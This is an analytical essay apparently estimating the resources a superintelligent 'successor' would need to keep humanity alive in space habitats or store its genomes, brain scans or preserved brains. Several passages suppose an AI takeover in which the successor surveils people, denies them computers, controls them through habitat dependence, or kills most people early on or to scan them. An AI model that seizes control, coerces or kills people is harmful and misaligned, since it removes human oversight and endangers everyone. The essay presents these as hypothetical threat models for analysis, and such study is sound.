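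*Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (Salotti, 2020) estimates that a Mars settlement needs at least 110 people, based on the working hours required to survive. The settlers would have to grow food, smelt metal, maintain buildings and raise children without help from Earth. A larger group can share equipment and specialise, which reduces the work per person, and 110 people have just enough hours to do everything. This minimum would not apply if a successor did the work itself.

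The anthropologist John Moore, whose model Hein and colleagues review, thought 80 to 150 people would be enough to avoid inbreeding on a voyage of several centuries. He based his model on small bands of hunter-gatherers and assumed that the travellers would eventually return to Earth, where their descendants could find partners from a much larger population. In a later simulation of 150 people under his rules, unhealthy inbreeding appeared after 200 years, and the population fell to about a third of its starting size.

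*Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) found that a crew descended from 98 founders could survive a 6,300-year voyage. All 100 simulated voyages with 98 founders succeeded, but only about half did with 50. The simulations allowed no inbreeding and adjusted births every year to keep the ship nearly full, at up to 450 people. They also included one disaster that affected 30 percent of the crew. Marin and Beluffi call 98 a lower limit because they left out mutation, natural selection and genetic drift (random changes in how common each gene is). The rules for births mattered more than the starting number. When women had two children on average, all born when the mothers were between 35 and 40, even a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years.

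The highest estimates come from the anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014), in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*. He recommends 40,000 people, 23,400 of them of reproductive age, for a voyage of only five generations. His number is much larger than the others because he wanted the travellers to arrive with healthy genetic diversity even after at least one severe catastrophe. According to Hein and colleagues, his full range was 14,000 to 44,000, and his absolute minimum was 10,000.

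Ten thousand is therefore a reasonable population to use for estimates. In the middle energy case, 10,000 people would use about 290 megawatts, less than a billionth of a billionth of the Sun's output. By Janhunen's scaling, a shielded dumbbell habitat for them would weigh roughly 100 tonnes per person, or a million tonnes in total, about the mass of a rock 90 metres across. Both figures are far lower than they would be for 8 billion people, but the habitat would have room for only one in every 800,000 of them.

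Genetic diversity could still run low over very long periods. With an effective population size of 1,000, Turyshev's formula gives 2 percent inbreeding after 40 generations but 18 percent after 400 generations, or roughly 10,000 years. The formula leaves out new mutations, which restore some diversity. Frozen sperm and eggs from people who never lived in the habitat could restore more.

### Births and population growth

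The totals so far are for a fixed population. If everyone lived to 75, keeping the population at 8 billion would require about 107 million births a year. If medicine extended lives to 1,000 years, 8 million births a year would be enough, and at today's birth rates the population would grow very fast.

A population of 8 billion growing at 1 percent a year would double every 70 years. Housing everyone in habitats like those Janhunen designed would use up the mass of Ceres in about 940 years. In the middle case, with 30 percent efficient solar cells, they would need all of the Sun's light in about 2,700 years. A successor that expected to exist for millions of years could not treat humanity's upkeep as small unless something limited the population.

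*Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) points out that living space and food production set a hard limit on any population in space, so births and arrivals must eventually balance deaths and departures. The successor could enforce that limit itself, or give humanity a fixed amount of matter and energy and let people decide how many children to have. A fixed allotment would cap the successor's costs, but a growing population would have less per person.

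### Medicine and moving people

A small settlement needs much of the medical knowledge and equipment that a large one does. Among 1,000 people, a condition that affects one person in a thousand each year is almost certain to appear within a decade. The settlement also can't store everything in advance, because many medicines have short shelf lives. Turyshev reports that, of 91 medicines on the International Space Station with shelf-life records, 54 had a maximum labelled shelf life of three years or less.

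Having children in space raises problems that more energy might not solve. No experiment has yet taken a mammal through its whole life cycle off Earth. In one study, female mice that spent 42 days in space could still become pregnant after they returned, but their daughters had fewer litters. A spinning habitat can provide normal gravity. Turyshev calculates that it would need a radius of 224 metres at two turns a minute. Children would still need protection from radiation.

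Moving everyone off Earth would take a one-off minimum of 5 × 10²⁰ joules, or ten months of the world's present energy supply, before any losses in the engines. This assumes 8 billion people, one tonne of spacecraft and supplies per passenger, and at least 63 megajoules to lift each kilogram out of Earth's gravity. Spacecraft with 100 seats, the number SpaceX is aiming for according to Salotti, would have to make about 22,000 flights a day for ten years. About 2,200 of those daily flights would be needed just to offset population growth of 80 million a year.

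### Guarding against a rival

The successor might use cameras, computers and small robots to stop people from building a second superintelligence. At one kilowatt per person, these would add 8 terawatts, about a sixth of the low energy total. Christiano's upper limit for such guarding, a trillionth of the successor's resources, would allow 48 kilowatts per person even if the successor had only one star. The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* likewise argues that containing any danger from humanity would take only a fraction of the resources set aside for people.

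Over very long periods, though, the guards would have to be extremely reliable. If people had a one-in-a-million chance each year of building a dangerous rival, they would probably build one within about 700,000 years. The successor could reduce the risk by watching people more closely or denying them powerful computers, but both would restrict their lives.

Habitats would make this control easier. Turyshev warns that an organisation that controls a settlement's air, water, jobs and transport can use residents' dependence on it to coerce them. A successor would have the same power and could also inspect every computer in the habitat.

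The danger would be greatest before the habitats existed, while billions of people still lived on Earth with their own weapons and factories. A comment under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that an AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to guard against missiles, sabotage and competing AI systems. At that stage it might kill most people, even if it could later have housed them all using a trillionth of its resources.

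## Storing human genomes

The lightest habitats for 8 billion people would weigh 64 billion tonnes. A record of all their genomes could weigh less than a gram, and it would need no food, air or guards. But genomes don't contain memories, so a successor that kept only the genomes would lose everyone now alive.

### The size of the archive

DNA is a chain of paired chemical units called bases. There are four kinds, and each pairs with only one partner, so a base pair has four possible values and holds two bits of data. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, or 775 megabytes. Each person has two copies, one from each parent, which makes 1.55 gigabytes. For everyone, that is

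8 × 10⁹ people × 1.55 × 10⁹ bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ bytes

or about 12 exabytes. Piovesan, Pelleri and colleagues (2019), in *On the length, weight and GC content of the human genome*, give slightly higher totals for the two copies together, 6.27 billion base pairs for men and 6.37 billion for women, which would add about 2 percent. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, have their own DNA, but it takes only 4 kilobytes per person.

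Twelve exabytes is a small amount of data by current standards. *Direct-Readout Optical Archival Storage in Fused Silica Using QR Microstructures* (2026) cites a forecast that the world's data will reach 394 zettabytes by 2028, about 32,000 times as much.

### Storing only the differences

Most of those 12 exabytes would repeat the same sequence 16 billion times. *A global reference for human genetic variation* (1000 Genomes Project Consortium, 2015) compared the genomes of 2,504 people from 26 populations with a reference genome, a standard sequence that geneticists share, and found that a typical person differed from it at 4.1 to 5.0 million sites. An archive could therefore store the reference once and only a list of differences for each person. Four bytes are enough to give any position in the genome, and a fifth can record the change and which copy has it. At 4.5 million differences,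 the list takes about 22 megabytes per person, or 180 petabytes for everyone (a petabyte is a thousandth of an exabyte).

A shared catalogue of variants reduces this further. Of the 88 million variants the consortium found, about 20 million occur in more than 0.5 percent of the chromosomes sampled, and these make up 96 to 99 percent of the differences in a typical genome. If the archive stores one numbered list of these common variants, each person needs one bit per variant for each of their two copies, which comes to 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes. The rarer variants, at most about 200,000 per person, take up to another megabyte. The total is about 50 petabytes, 1/250 of the full archive.

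Genomes can be compressed further because people inherit nearby variants together. Outside Africa, a common variant typically has 15 to 20 others that predict it well, so many of the 40 million bits are redundant. If both of a child's parents are in the archive, the child's genome fits in a kilobyte, as a list of where the parents' chromosomes recombined plus about 70 new mutations.

Repetitive DNA is harder to compress because people can differ in long stretches of it. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022) added nearly 200 million base pairs, mostly repetitive, that earlier references left out or got wrong. Storing that much sequence in full for every person would take 0.8 exabytes, 16 times as much as storing all the other differences. That is probably an upper limit, since relatives share much of this DNA too.

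Compression also makes some errors more serious, because a wrong letter in the reference affects everyone's genome instead of just one person's. The reference and the catalogue together take only a couple of gigabytes, though, so the successor could easily keep thousands of copies.

### Drives, glass and DNA

Ordinary hard drives could already hold the full archive. Seagate's current generation of drives holds about 40 terabytes each, according to the Chinese news report *希捷HAMR产能已卖到2028年* (华商网, 2026). The archive would fill 310,000 of these, which would weigh about 220 tonnes at 700 grams each. In a report on more than 344,000 of its own drives, the storage company Backblaze (2026) found that 1.36 percent failed in 2025. At that rate, about 4,200 of the archive's drives would fail each year. Keeping them all spinning would take about 2.5 megawatts, three millionths of the power that 8 billion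 human bodies use.

Glass lasts much longer. In *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, Allison, Anderson and colleagues describe Silica, a Microsoft system that uses very short laser pulses to write tiny marks inside a glass plate. A plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick holds 4.8 terabytes in 301 layers. Everyone's full genomes would fill 2.6 million plates weighing about 160 tonnes, as much as the lightest habitats for 20 people. At 10.1 nanojoules per bit, writing them would take about 10¹² joules, which 8 billion human bodies use in just over a second. One laser beam writes only 25.6 megabits per second, so finishing in a year would take about 120,000 beams.

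The lifetime of the glass is extrapolated. Allison and colleagues artificially aged written samples, and the results suggest that the data would last more than 10,000 years in borosilicate, a cheaper glass. Slides from Project Silica (2026) give the capacity of a borosilicate plate as 2 terabytes. They also report that the research project ended in 2025 and that the laser is the only remaining obstacle to a commercial product.

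DNA is by far the densest of these media. To store a file, a machine makes short artificial strands whose bases encode the data, each with a label that gives its place in the file. Reading the file back means sequencing the strands. In *Probing the physical limits of reliable DNA data retrieval*, Organick, Chen and colleagues (2020) diluted a mixture of strands to find out how few copies they needed. They still recovered their files without errors with an average of ten copies of each strand, a density of 17 exabytes per gram.

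Gimpel, Remschak and colleagues (2026) raised the record for DNA storage density to 43 exabytes per gram. In *Comparison of state-of-the-art error-correction coding*, they tested six methods of encoding data and correcting errors, first in simulations and then in the laboratory. They reached 13 exabytes per gram with a second way of making the DNA strands, and they judge 117 feasible with existing technology.

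Both teams worked with files of less than 20 kilobytes, so these densities have been demonstrated nowhere near exabyte scale. They also include only the DNA. Organick and colleagues added random strands to imitate a much larger archive, equivalent to about 7 terabytes in 50 microlitres of liquid. At that concentration, everyone's genomes would take up about 90 litres.

| Medium | Full genomes, 12 exabytes | Differences only, 50 petabytes | Estimated lifetime |
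|---|---|---|---|
| Hard drives, 40 terabytes each | 220 tonnes | 0.9 tonnes | 5 to 30 years |
| Silica glass, 4.8 terabytes per plate | 160 tonnes | 0.7 tonnes | over 10,000 years |
| Borosilicate glass, 2 terabytes per plate | 400 tonnes | 1.6 tonnes | over 10,000 years |
| DNA at 13 exabytes per gram | 1 gram | 4 milligrams | about 1,000 years |
| DNA at 43 exabytes per gram | 0.3 grams | 1.2 milligrams | about 1,000 years |

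The lifetimes for drives and DNA are the ones El-Shaikh, Seeger and Heinis (2026) use in *An Economic Analysis of DNA-based Data Storage Systems*. They calculate that DNA storage must become 100 million to a billion times cheaper to compete with present archives, almost entirely because making the strands is expensive. On current trends, that would happen in 2332. If the price of making DNA fell as fast as the price of reading it has, about 48 percent a year, writing to DNA would cost no more than writing to tape by 2090. These dates are weak evidence about what a successor with better chemistry could do, since every dividing cell copies its whole genome within hours.

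Living cells already store DNA at close to the physical limit. According to Piovesan and colleagues, the DNA in one cell weighs 6.46 picograms on average, so one cell from each of 8 billion people would contain

8 × 10⁹ × 6.46 × 10⁻¹² g ≈ 0.05 g

of DNA. That is about the same as 12 exabytes at 227 exabytes per gram, which Gimpel and colleagues give as the theoretical maximum for double-stranded DNA. Artificial storage is heavier because it needs spare copies and error correction. A single human body contains about 19 grams of DNA, nearly 400 times as much as one cell from everyone.

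### Collecting the genomes

In February 2026, Element Biosciences (2026) announced a benchtop machine that sequences a human genome for $100. In October, Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a system that it says can sequence one for $60. Sequencing all 8 billion people would cost $800 billion at the first price and $480 billion at the second.

Such headline prices can leave out much of the work. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* notes that the earlier "$1,000 genome" counted only the chemicals used in sequencing. A full medical service, with laboratory checks and interpretation by doctors, sells for $599, according to LabCritics' *Human Longevity Drops a $599 Clinical-Grade Genome*. At that price, covering everyone on Earth would cost $4.8 trillion. An archive would not need the medical interpretation, but someone would still have to collect a sample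 from every person.

Cheap genomes are also incomplete. Most low-cost machines read DNA in short fragments, which software then has to place in the genome, and this is difficult in repetitive regions. *A high-resolution human pangenome structural variant resource for improved disease association* (2026) cites estimates that this method misses up to 60 percent of the larger complex variants. Machines that read longer fragments do better. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* (2026) describes a study that used them on 65 people and assembled 39 percent of the chromosomes from end to end, or nearly so.

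A successor could put off sequencing by keeping frozen or dried samples. At 20 milligrams per person, these would weigh 160 tonnes, as much as the glass archive.

It would need far fewer genomes if it cared about the species rather than each person's DNA. The 1000 Genomes Project Consortium sequenced 2,504 people and found more than 99 percent of the single-letter variants that have a frequency above 1 percent in a range of ancestries. Those people's full genomes would fit on one glass plate. Ten thousand genomes, one for each member of the small population considered earlier, would fit on four plates and cost $600,000 to sequence at $60 per genome.

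### Keeping the archive readable

All storage media decay, so an archive survives by storing extra data and replacing what is lost. Error correction calculates this extra data from the original. In the simplest case, an archive stores two numbers and their sum, and if any one of the three is lost, it can be calculated from the other two. Organick and colleagues added 15 percent more DNA strands in this way, which let them recover a file with up to 13 percent of its strands missing. Adding 50 percent more would have let them recover it with up to a third missing.

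DNA archives also contain many copies of each strand, and the number needed depends on how long the archive has to last. *Information decay and enzymatic information recovery for DNA data storage* (2022) recommends choosing the storage time first, because it determines how much DNA will decay. If reading the archive requires ten intact copies of each strand, and half the strands break in a certain period, an archive meant to last three such periods has to start with 80 copies, which weigh eight times as much as ten. Each further period doubles the weight, so for very long storage, making fresh copies periodically is better.

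Copying takes little energy if the medium lasts. Rewriting the full glass archive every 10,000 years for a million years would take about 10¹⁴ joules, an average of three watts for all of humanity's genomes. Even if making and reading the plates took ten times as much energy as writing them, the total would be about 35 watts, less than one human body uses. Hard drives replaced every ten years would have to be copied 100,000 times over the same period, and factories would have to keep making them.

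Accidents are a greater danger than slow decay. If an archive at a single site had a one-in-a-thousand chance of destruction each century, it would almost certainly be gone within a million years. If three sites each faced that risk independently, and any lost copy were replaced by the end of the century, the chance of losing every copy within a million years would be about one in 100,000. Three glass archives would weigh about 500 tonnes.

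### Turning genomes back into people

A successor that had only the data would first have to turn it back into DNA. El-Shaikh and colleagues note that current machines reliably make strands of only 100 to 300 bases, so more than 20 million pieces would have to be joined in the right order to make one person's genome. Sperm and eggs also carry chemical marks that switch off certain genes depending on which parent they came from. A plain sequence of bases does not include these marks, and embryos that lack them usually fail to develop.

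The DNA then needs an egg cell to supply the membranes, proteins and mitochondria that let an embryo start growing. Cells normally get these from earlier cells, so the archive would have to include frozen eggs, or the successor would have to build egg cells from scratch.

Each embryo would need about nine months in a womb, natural or artificial. At 107 million births a year, replacing all 8 billion people would take 75 years, with 80 million wombs in use at any one time. Starting with 10,000 children and letting the population grow by 2 percent a year would take about 700 years, but it would need far fewer artificial wombs because the first generation could carry the next.

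Newborns usually get many of their gut bacteria from their mothers, which help them digest food and develop an immune system. The bacteria's genomes would add only about a megabyte per species to the archive, but the successor would have to grow the bacteria as well as crops.

The first children would have no human parents, so machines would have to feed, comfort, talk to and teach them for years. Talking to them would be essential because children learn language only from others who use it. Books and recordings could preserve much of human culture, and 100 million books of one megabyte each would fill 21 glass plates. But people learn many skills and customs by practicing them with others, and after a gap with nobody alive, the children would depend on the successor's recordings and its ability to teach.

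Raising 8 billion children to the age of 18 would take 2.7 × 10²² joules at 6 kilowatts per person, the low figure for habitats. That is 27 billion times the energy needed to write their genomes in glass, though a completed Dyson swarm would collect that much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. After 18, they would need the same upkeep as anyone else for the rest of their lives.

The archive uses few resources mainly because it postpones these demands. The delay would help a successor most in its early years, before it had a Dyson swarm. An impatient successor would have a further reason to wait. If it valued everything 1 percent less for each year of delay, a demand 500 years away would count for less than 1 percent of its full amount. A successor could also keep the archive forever without restoring anyone, and would then never have to meet these demands.

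Even a complete restoration would not bring back the people who gave the samples. Identical twins have nearly the same genome but separate memories. Someone grown from a stored genome would be like a twin of the donor, born long after the donor died and with no memory of the donor's life. A brain scan might preserve those memories, but it would take more than a trillion times as much data as a genome.

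## Storing brain scans or preserved brains

To restore particular people with their memories, a successor would need their brains, as preserved tissue or as scans. Preserved tissue weighs about as much as the living brain and takes little energy to keep. A scan is easier to copy and send, but making one with present methods could use more energy than the person's body would use in 100,000 years.

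### From tissue to file

Scanning begins with fixation, in which technicians pump aldehydes (chemicals such as formaldehyde) through the brain's blood vessels to bind its proteins together and stop decay. This preserves each cell's structure, but nobody knows how to bring a fixed cell back to life.

The next step depends on the microscope. Electron microscopes can show every synapse, but only at the surface of a sample or in a very thin slice. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals to make cell membranes visible, then cut it into blocks and shave the blocks into slices as thin as 30 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A human brain is about 167 millimetres long, so it would yield more than five million slices from front to back.

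Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. A laboratory soaks it in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly, until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish the synapses. Expanding one brain 16-fold in each direction would increase its volume about 4,000-fold, producing about five cubic metres of gel.

Software then aligns the images and follows each neuron from one image to the next. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a nerve fibre one millimetre long can run through 50,000 images. One mistake can split a neuron in two or merge it with its neighbour, so proofreaders check and correct the results to produce the finished map, called the connectome.

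Making such a map is slow even for a tiny brain. Darth Sahara's *10 лет, 166 000 нейронов и 125 млн связей* (September 2026) reported that a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system had taken ten years to make. The map contains 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons.

### Why scanning destroys the brain

Both kinds of microscope need dead tissue that has been fixed and cut up. Imaging a living brain in the same detail is much harder, because living tissue scatters light. In a living mouse, microscopes can resolve single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Functional MRI covers the whole human brain, but each measurement averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

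X-rays penetrate further, and an Asian-Pacific project called SYNAPSE plans to use them to map a whole human brain at a resolution of 0.3 micrometres. That is enough to follow long nerve fibres but not to see individual connections, since the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 0.02 to 0.03 micrometres wide. Finer X-ray images need doses of radiation that can damage even preserved tissue and would kill a living brain.

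A successor might invent a gentler method. Zanichelli and colleagues are pessimistic about recording the activity of every neuron in a living mouse at once. The only possible exception they mention is neural dust, a type of tiny sensor, which they call speculative. Without such a breakthrough, a successor would have to either kill people to scan them or wait until they died.

### How much data a scan contains

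An average brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres. Connectome researchers usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 10 nanometres, one brain contains

1.2 × 10⁻³ m³ / (10⁻⁸ m)³ = 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels

A brain scan of 1.2 sextillion voxels takes up 2.4 zettabytes at two bytes per voxel. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that makes such images 128 times smaller without making the neurons harder to reconstruct. That reduces the scan to about 19 exabytes, which is still more than the full genomes of all 8 billion people would take up.

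The connectome alone is much smaller. Recording which of the brain's 86 billion neurons lies on the other side of a synapse takes 37 bits, or about five bytes. Another five bytes could record the synapse's position, type and size. A human brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, so a list of them all would take 1 to 10 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a stored human connectome would take between 1 petabyte and 100 exabytes, depending on compression, and two or three times as much with backups. The low end is enough for a list of synapses, and the high end would hold all the images after 24-fold compression.

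The world's total storage capacity in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes by one estimate. A single uncompressed brain scan would fill 15 percent of it. Storing 1 petabyte for each of 8 billion people would take 500 times that capacity, and storing compressed scan images for each of them would take more than 9 million times that capacity.

The table converts these amounts into mass, before backups, using Microsoft's glass plates and DNA at 13 exabytes per gram.

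| What the archive keeps | Data per person | Glass per person | Glass for 8 billion | DNA for 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of synapses | 1 petabyte | 13 kg | 1.1 × 10⁸ tonnes | 0.6 tonnes |
| Images, compressed 128-fold | 19 exabytes | 250 tonnes | 2 × 10¹² tonnes | 12,000 tonnes |
| High estimate from Zanichelli and colleagues | 100 exabytes | 1,300 tonnes | 1 × 10¹³ tonnes | 62,000 tonnes |
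| Images, uncompressed | 2.4 zettabytes | 32,000 tonnes | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ tonnes | 1.5 million tonnes |

One person's compressed brain images, stored in glass, would weigh about 30 times as much as the lightest habitat for that person. Writing them would take 1.5 × 10¹² joules, as much energy as a human body uses in 480 years. If glass were the best medium available, a successor that wanted to save matter would do better to keep people alive than to store their images. DNA storage would remove this problem if it works at that scale, because the same images would weigh about 1.4 grams per person.

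### The cost of one scan

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 20 of these microscopes would take about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years. Finishing in five years would require 38,000 microscopes. Each costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintenance over those five years costs about the same, which puts the total between $38 billion and $760 billion. With moderately priced microscopes, the total would be around $100 billion.

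Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. In the best demonstration so far, a standard light microscope took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. At that speed, one microscope would take almost 900,000 years to image a human brain. Some light microscopes that illuminate a whole plane of the sample at once already record voxels 56 times faster, but not yet at the resolution needed. If they could reach that resolution without slowing down, one microscope would take about 16,000 years. Finishing in a year would then require about 16,000 microscopes, which would cost $4 billion at $250,000 each, plus chemicals and labour.

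Storage adds little to this cost. At $20 per terabyte, hard drives would cost about $375 million for the compressed images and $20,000 for a list of synapses.

Proofreading has been a much larger expense. For the cubic millimetre of human brain that researchers mapped in 2024, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they checked. At 3.5 hours each, correcting the 86 billion neurons in one brain would take 300 billion hours, or 150 million years of full-time work, and would cost $3 trillion even at $10 an hour.

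However, Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the average cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, to about $100 for recent maps of small animals. He also led the project behind the report by Zanichelli and colleagues. A summary of that report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), shows the cost falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost $86 billion. For the total to be about $1 billion, each neuron would have to cost about a cent. Human neurons are also much larger and more complicated than a fly's, so a low cost per neuron in flies doesn't guarantee a low cost in humans.

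AI already does part of the proofreading. Google's PATHFINDER proposes ways to join fragments of neurons, then checks whether the resulting shapes look like real neurons. Its developers report that this makes proofreading up to 84 times faster than earlier estimates for a mouse brain. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on human corrections to the male fly's connectome. They found that it could deliver 90 percent of the value of one kind of proofreading at a fifth of the cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, work that would have taken a person four years.

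These gains are not yet enough for a human brain. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. At that rate, one brain would still take 18 billion hours. At $10 an hour, that would cost $180 billion, 45 times what the light microscopes would cost. But Schons says many experts expect automation to solve proofreading soon. Assuming it does, he extrapolates from mouse brains that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion in total, and each later one tens of billions.

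Another approach is to make the neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit, fills neurons with different combinations of proteins that act as barcodes. Software can then recognise a neuron on both sides of a damaged slice without following it through the gap. E11 Bio (2024) predicted that barcodes, expansion microscopy and faster software would together make whole-brain connectomes at least 100 times cheaper. But viruses have to carry the barcode genes into the neurons while the brain is still alive, so the method could not help people who had already died. Even one of the better viruses that can travel through the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of cells.

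### Scanning everyone

At $4 billion each, 8 billion scans would cost 3.2 × 10¹⁹ dollars, or the world's present economic output for more than a quarter of a million years. That figure says little about a successor that makes its own microscopes and pays no wages, so energy is a better measure. Suppose each microscope uses one kilowatt, including its lasers, cameras and computers. One scan then takes

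16,000 years × 3.16 × 10⁷ s/year × 1,000 W ≈ 5 × 10¹⁴ J

A human body would use that much energy in 160,000 years. Someone in the low-energy habitat, using 6 kilowatts, would take about 2,700 years. A successor that scanned people to save energy would therefore have to keep the scans switched off for thousands of years before it saved any.

Scanning everyone would take 4 × 10²⁴ joules, or 6,700 years of the world's present energy supply. A complete Dyson swarm would collect that much in about a hundredth of a second. Tracing the neurons could take even more energy than imaging them. It would add 1.2 × 10¹⁵ joules per brain, assuming a million operations per voxel and chips that perform 10¹² operations per joule.

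To scan 8 billion people in a century, a successor would also need 160 microscopes per person, running continuously. At half a tonne each, they would weigh 80 tonnes per person, ten times as much as the lightest habitat. The successor could recycle them afterwards, or use fewer and take longer.

Automation would remove the need for proofreaders and laboratory staff, but machines would still have to fix, cut, swell, stain and image every brain. Schons doubts that AI will speed up brain emulation as much as it speeds up software, because chemistry limits the speed of many steps and each step depends on the one before. One published expansion method takes four to five days from fixation to final image, even for thin pieces of tissue. Such delays limit how soon the first scan could be ready, but they matter less for billions of scans, because a successor could process huge numbers of brains at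 once. Together, the brains would swell to about 39 cubic kilometres of gel, most of it water that the successor could reuse.

Better instruments might also greatly reduce the energy needed for scanning. A photon of green light carries about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If the microscope needed a thousand photons for every voxel, the light for a whole brain would total 480,000 joules, which a human body uses in 80 minutes. Real microscopes lose most of their light and use energy for much else, but present methods use about a billion times more than this, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

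### Keeping the tissue

A successor could also keep the brains themselves and scan them later, or not at all. With fluid and a container, a preserved brain might weigh 3 kilograms. Eight billion of them would weigh 24 million tonnes and fit in a cube 290 metres on a side. Glass plates recording only the synapses of the same people would weigh more than four times as much.

Several organisations already sell brain preservation. According to its *Services* page, the non-profit Sparks Brain Preservation charges a standard price of $45,000 to fix a brain and keep it in preservative fluid at refrigerator temperature. Most of this pays for reaching the patient quickly after death. At that price, preserving everyone would cost $360 trillion, about three years of world economic output. Storage is a small part of the cost. *Questioning assumptions*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, suggests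 $300 per brain for long-term storage and notes that a brain bank in Geneva holds more than 10,000 brains in liquid, many of which have been there for decades.

Freezing costs more. Sparks Brain Preservation charges an extra $8,000 to keep a fixed brain in liquid nitrogen, at about −196 °C, and says this probably preserves the brain slightly less well because the tissue cracks. Alcor, a cryonics organisation, charges $80,000 to preserve a head and $220,000 for a whole body, according to Nectome, which has developed a competing method.

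The condition of a preserved brain depends heavily on how soon preservation starts. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) describes Nectome's experiments on pigs. The brain's fine structure survived well when the team began to wash out the blood and fix the brain less than about 14 minutes after the heart stopped, but cells had clearly begun to break down when they started closer to 18 minutes. The company plans to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon, where doctors can legally help them die, so that preservation can begin as soon as a doctor confirms death.

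Sparks Brain Preservation is much less strict. It says fixation up to 24 to 48 hours after death may preserve enough structure, especially if the body stays cool, but warns that nobody has established the limit. The two positions are compatible if a damaged brain still contains enough information to work out its original wiring. Nectome's pig experiments are good evidence that early fixation works, but they don't show that everything is lost after 18 minutes.

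Fixing the tissue before cooling it has a longer record. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* shows a pig brain that Robert McIntyre entered for the foundation's prize, which required the connectome of a whole large mammal's brain to survive. He used a method that he and Gregory Fahy had described in 2015. Antifreeze takes longer to soak into a human brain, which is larger. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* reports that soaking a whole human brain took about 10 months, and that freezing too early left what looked like damage from ice crystals. Soaking time grows roughly with the square of the thickness, so slabs one centimetre thick might need only a few days, but this would require cutting up the brain first.

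Other researchers try to preserve brains by cold alone, which might leave the cells able to work again. Future Timeline (2026) describes a team that revived electrical activity in frozen mouse brain tissue in 2025, but only in small samples. There is little evidence for whole human brains. *Honey I shrunk the brain*, a review of one such method, notes that the method's human data come from a single man of 73. His brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he was declared dead, and preservation began three hours later. A comment under *Nectome all that I know* estimates an 80 percent chance that a brain simply dropped into liquid nitrogen loses too much for even a superintelligence to restore the same person. That is one person's guess, but the evidence for fixation is much stronger if the aim is a later scan.

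Fixed brains need very little power to store. A household refrigerator uses about 40 watts and could hold roughly a hundred brains, so storing 8 billion would take about 3 gigawatts, less than half a percent of the power that 8 billion living bodies use. Brains stored in space might need no refrigeration, because a dark object at Earth's distance from the Sun settles at about 5 °C, close to refrigerator temperature. Preservation over thousands of years is less certain, since the oldest brains in collections give no direct evidence for such long periods. The tissue would also need shielding from cosmic rays, which would slowly break up its molecules.

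Collecting the brains would be the hardest part. With a stable population and lifespans of 75 years, about 290,000 people would die every day, often unexpectedly, and a preservation team would have to reach each of them within minutes. A successor willing to kill people could avoid this difficulty by choosing when they died.

### What a scan may miss

A connectome records which neurons connect, but how a connection behaves also depends on its molecules. Two synapses that look the same can contain different receptors and respond differently to the same signal. Zanichelli and colleagues note that electron microscopy shows little about receptors, ion channels or the chemicals neurons signal with. Some neurons also pass electricity directly to each other through gap junctions about 2 nanometres wide, which are hard to find with electron microscopes.

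Expansion microscopy can label particular proteins with coloured dyes, and researchers have distinguished about 20 proteins in the same tissue. Schons warns that an accurate model of a neuron's activity might need hundreds of molecular labels. More labels require more imaging and produce more data. A scan in 30 colours would take up 72 zettabytes, or about 560 exabytes after 128-fold compression.

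A scan also captures only one moment. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish as a person learns, and Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that the rules behind these changes may matter as much as the connections. An emulation with the right connections and the wrong rules might behave normally for a few minutes but form new memories badly, or gradually drift from the original person's personality.

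Schons describes a 2024 model from Berkeley that used the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. When the researchers stimulated its taste neurons with simulated sugar, the resulting activity was reasonably close to recordings from real flies. However, they had silenced most of the model's brain, and the model didn't learn, fly or court. The experiment supports the idea that wiring determines much of what a brain does, but it provides very little evidence about whether a connectome preserves an individual's memories.

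Some gaps in a scan would be easier to fill than others. If all human brains follow roughly the same rules of learning, a successor could work out those rules later from animals or lab-grown cells and apply them to old scans. But the number of receptors at a particular synapse may depend on the person's experiences. If the scan didn't record that number and nothing else in the scan reveals it, no later discovery can recover it.

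Mistakes of this kind could go unnoticed for a long time. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would behave like a generic person, not a specific one. Even a convincing emulation of this sort would not show that a scan had captured someone's memories. A better test would be to teach an animal something, scan its brain and check whether the emulation remembered it. Errors in an emulation's learning rules might appear only after it had run for months or years.

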